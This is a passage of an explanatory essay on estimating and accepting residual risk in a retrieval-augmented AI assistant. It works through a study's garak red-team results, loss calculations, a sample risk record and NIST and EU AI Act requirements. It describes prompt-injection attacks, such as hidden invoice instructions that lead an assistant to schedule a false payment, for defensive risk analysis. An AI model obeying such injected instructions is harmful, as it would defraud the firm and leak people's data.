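The mean of a triangular distribution is the sum of its three values divided by three. For a leak of personal data, that is ($5,000 + $50,000 + $500,000) / 3, or $185,000. Multiplying by the 0.98 chance of success gives $181,300, almost the same as the simulated $181,223. The simulation is therefore unnecessary for calculating the expected loss, though it helps show how widely losses can vary.

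With either access control or redaction, the probability of a leak is 1/52, so the exact expected loss is $3,558. The simulated values of $3,157 and $3,685 differ only by chance.

By the same check, the exact expected loss with the guardrails is about $100 higher than the baseline, because five more divergence attempts succeeded and every other count stayed the same. The reported saving of $1,456 and the resulting return of 0.05 came from random variation between simulations. Moulton and colleagues also conclude that the guardrails didn't measurably reduce risk, but they tested only one configuration and suggest that a broader policy or an earlier check might work better.

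### How to read a loss exceedance curve

An expected loss of $3,558 is less than the $5,000 minimum for a leak, so no single attack could ever cost that amount. The attack either fails and costs nothing, or succeeds and costs $185,000 on average. A loss exceedance curve shows this spread by giving the probability that the loss is greater than each amount L:

P(loss > L) = P(success) × P(loss > L, if the attack succeeds)

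For a leak of personal data, the second factor is (500,000 − L)² / (495,000 × 450,000) when L is between $50,000 and $500,000. The table gives points on three curves. Its last column replaces Laplace's estimate with 5.8%, the 95% upper bound after 50 clean attempts.

| Loss greater than | No control | Control on, 1.9% chance of success | Control on, 5.8% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 89% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
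| $100,000 | 70% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| $200,000 | 40% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| $400,000 | 4.4% | 0.09% | 0.3% |

The third row applies to a firm that could survive a loss of $200,000 but nothing larger. A single attack has a 40% chance of ruining that firm without a control, and a chance of between about 0.8% and 2.3% with one. All three curves reach zero at $500,000 only because Moulton and colleagues assumed that no leak costs more.

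### Why access control came out ahead

Moulton and colleagues made the personal data unavailable to the retriever, as a perfect policy would for a user with no rights, but did not install a working access-control system. Their test therefore couldn't detect wrong permissions or an outdated copy of them in the index, which are the faults that tests on pairs of accounts are designed to find. It also included no user who was entitled to the data, so deleting the corpus would have produced an equally good score.

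The access-control result also includes reductions that are hard to explain. Successful prompt injections fell from 500 to zero, although keeping personal data out of retrieval should prevent leaks of that data but not stop the model from following an instruction in the question. Moulton and colleagues write that access control can deny or rewrite a request before it reaches the model, but their description of the experiment mentions only that the corpus was inaccessible. A fault in the scoring could also produce such an abrupt change, and they mention verifying only the detector they wrote for personal data.

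The two kinds of injection account for $118,078 of the $294,746 saving, or 40%. If the firm counts only the reduction in leaks of personal data, access control and redaction return nearly the same amount per dollar, at 5.94 and 5.92.

Moulton and colleagues assigned the controls equal costs so that differences in return would reflect only differences in risk reduction. The return therefore ranks the controls in the same order as the total losses do. Redaction would have the better return if access control cost more than 1.64 times as much. Suppose that correcting years of careless permissions costs $100,000 and installing redaction software costs $10,000. The returns would be 2.9 for access control and 17.9 for redaction. Access control would still save more after subtracting its cost, about $195,000 compared with $169,000, so a firm that can afford either one shouldn't choose by the return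 alone.

### What the simulation treats as a loss

The simulation assigns a dollar loss to every successful probe. Making the model repeat a piece of text counts as a loss of $3,700 on average, even if nobody is harmed. The total may also count some harm twice, because an injection can cause a leak of personal data.

The method also leaves out how often attacks happen. Its total is the expected loss from one attack of each kind, but Moulton and colleagues describe the $30,000 cost of access control as annualised. The two figures can be compared only if each attack happens once a year. If each happened once every ten years, access control would save about $29,500 a year, slightly less than it costs.

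The choice of model and attacks limits the results further. In three of the five families, every attempt on the unprotected service succeeded. A control would make less difference on a model that already resisted some of these attacks. Moulton and colleagues say they tested the controls against evolving attack techniques, but they used garak's standard probes, apart from their own probe for personal data. Only the attack-generation family used a model to write new prompts, and it made 25 attempts per configuration. They also didn't test harmless questions, so the results don't show how much redaction or access control would reduce the service's usefulness.

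### Changing one assumption at a time

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs of a calculation to see which ones affect the result most. The table shows one for leaks of personal data with access control or redaction in place, starting from one attempt a year.

| Assumption changed | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None: 1.9% chance of success, one attempt, maximum loss of $500,000 | $3,600 |
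| 5.8% chance of success, the 95% upper bound | $10,800 |
| Maximum loss of $2 million | $13,200 |
| Ten attempts a year | $35,600 |
| All three changes | $398,000 |

Using the upper bound triples the loss. The maximum loss also has a large effect because it makes up about 90% of the sum that determines the mean. It is usually the hardest of the three values to estimate. Doubling the minimum from $5,000 to $10,000 would raise the expected loss by less than 1%. The last row combines three pessimistic assumptions, so it is less likely than any one of them alone.

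If the attempts are independent, ten a year also raise the chance of at least one leak to 18%, or to 45% with the upper bound. Multiplying losses by the number of attempts works only when successful attempts are rare. Without a control, the expected loss from ten attempts would be $1.8 million, but the firm would probably close the service after the first leak, and leaking the same records again might cost much less.

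The return on control is far less sensitive than the remaining loss to the chance that an attack succeeds despite the control. Using the upper bound of that chance for leaks of personal data triples the remaining loss from them, but lowers the return on access control only from 9.82 to 9.57, because most of the return comes from the very high loss in the unprotected service. The study therefore supports buying a control more strongly than it supports accepting the risk that remains.

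### When a range or a rating is better than a total

The expected loss with access control, $18,966, is stated to the dollar, but rerunning the simulation with the same inputs would typically change it by about $400. Uncertainty about the inputs is many times larger. When the firm has some data on each input, it should report a rounded range and state the assumptions behind the low and high figures.

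If an organization has almost no data on a threat, such as an employee altering a contract, an ordinal rating such as low, medium or high may be less misleading than a numerical estimate. Ratings are also useful for deciding which threats to test first, and for harms that are hard to price, such as the exposure of a patient's diagnosis.

Ratings show the order of levels but not the distance between them, so multiplying ratings can mislead. Ward and Harguess rated both poisoning and disclosure "Low" with controls in place, but their scores of 6.94 and 10.41 don't mean that disclosure is 50% riskier. If a likelihood rating of 3 means one attack a decade and a rating of 6 means one a week, doubling the rating means attacks are about 520 times as frequent. The firm can partly avoid this problem by defining each level, for example "medium" as one to ten successful attacks per decade.

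### What a residual-risk record should state

When the firm accepts a risk, it should write down what it is accepting and on what evidence. A residual-risk record for instructions hidden in invoices might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hidden instructions in an invoice make the assistant schedule a false payment |
| Threat model | An outsider who can email invoices and practise on a copy of the classifier. Stolen supplier accounts and employees have separate records |
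| Configuration | The recorded versions of the model, classifier, permissions and payment limits |
| Evidence | Three successes in 600 separately written adaptive attacks on an isolated copy |
| Uncertainty | Success rate of 0.5%, with a 95% upper bound of 1.3%. Between 10 and 100 attempts a year. No tests with Polish invoices |
| Expected loss | $200 to $5,200 a year, at $4,000 per success |
| Owner | The finance director |
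| Expiry | Six months after the test, or on any change of model, classifier or tools |
| Withdrawal | The assistant loses access to payments if one false payment goes through or the classifier stops running |

The low end of the expected loss assumes ten attempts and a 0.5% success rate, and the high end assumes 100 attempts and a 1.3% success rate. Monitoring could narrow the estimated range of attempts, but only to the extent that it detects them.

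The risk owner should have the authority to spend money on reducing the risk or to switch the assistant off. The engineer who built the classifier can supply evidence but has an interest in the risk being accepted. A named person should also be responsible for acting when the conditions for withdrawal are met, because an alert on a Friday evening achieves little if nobody on duty is allowed to disconnect the payment software.

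The finance director can accept a loss to the firm, but employees whose personal data might leak have not agreed to bear that risk. The firm therefore can't decide whether to accept the risk just by comparing its own expected loss with the cost of a control. It should record who else could be harmed and what it has told them.

### What NIST says about remaining risk

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide separate from its general Risk Management Framework, doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Organisations should follow any tolerance set by law or by their sector, and define a reasonable one themselves where no guidelines exist.

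NIST says that residual risk directly affects users and other people, so it treats documentation as a way to make providers fully consider the risks of deployment and to inform users about them. NIST also says that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive because it wastes resources on failures that nobody can prevent entirely. But if the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage it.

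NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it high or low. An empty row in a coverage matrix therefore can't be counted as zero in a total. The developer of a hosted assistant may not disclose how it measured risk, or may use measures that don't match the customer's. The customer should then record the developer's claims separately from what the customer has tested.

### What the EU AI Act requires

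For "high-risk" AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires risk management measures such that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't give a number (European Commission, *Article 9*, including the July 2026 amendments). A low total risk is not enough if one hazard remains unacceptable. In the study by Moulton and colleagues, for example, latent injection made up almost half the remaining loss with access control in place, and would need to be justified separately.

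The Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company can't settle the legal question by calculating its own losses. The provider, broadly the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

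Providers must test before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Article 9 doesn't specify how to allow for uncertainty in the result. If a provider sets a threshold of 3% for leaks and observes none in 50 attempts, Laplace's estimate of 1.9% would pass, but the 95% upper bound of 5.8% would fail. The provider should decide which figure to use when it sets the threshold.

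Most RAG systems are probably outside these rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside assessment, or is itself such a product. Systems for uses listed in Annex III are also high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

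The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts from the purpose the provider specifies. An assistant that looks up payment terms would normally not be high-risk, but the same software sold to rank job applicants probably would be.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment systems. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

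The rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The amended provision doesn't specify whether replacing a RAG system's model or adding a tool counts as a significant change, although either can invalidate earlier security tests.

Legal scholars disagree about how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the approach in the European Commission's original proposal unworkable. It supported amendments that would have the decision consider reasonableness and weigh costs against benefits, along with more involvement from affected groups and more guidance from regulators. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to the principle that risk should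 be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, an operator keeps adding safeguards until the next one would take effort out of proportion to the reduction in risk. The operator would have to explain why it rejected further safeguards, even if the expected loss was already below its own limit.

### Do the numbers lend false precision?

Supporters of quantified acceptance can point out that numbers make assumptions easier to criticize. Moulton and colleagues published their counts, loss ranges and formula, so a reader can find that the guardrails' return of 0.05 was due to chance and that access control's lead depends on unexplained results. A rating of "Low" gives the reader much less to check. Managers can also use numbers to compare a control's cost with its benefit, and to notice when a new tool has raised the possible loss tenfold.

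Critics can reply that most of the inputs are guesses, and that a calculation makes them look like measurements. The range for a leak of personal data is $5,000 to $500,000, and nothing in the attack tests supports either end. Threats that nobody tested add nothing to the total, so a firm can lower its reported risk by testing less. NIST warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed. A manager who sees a small, exact figure may also stop asking what it leaves out.

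The critics are right about single totals, but a manager who calls a risk "Low" without using numbers has still made assumptions about how often attacks will come and how much they will cost. A better test of a calculation is whether the decision stays the same across the plausible range of inputs. On the study's figures, access control is worth $30,000 a year if each kind of attack happens at least about once a decade, so a firm that expects more can buy it without knowing the exact rate. But if the firm's limit for leaks of personal data is $50,000 a year, the range of $3,600 to $398,000 doesn't support accepting the remaining risk. The firm would first have to narrow the range with more attack tests and better data on attempts and losses, or limit how many records a single leak could expose.
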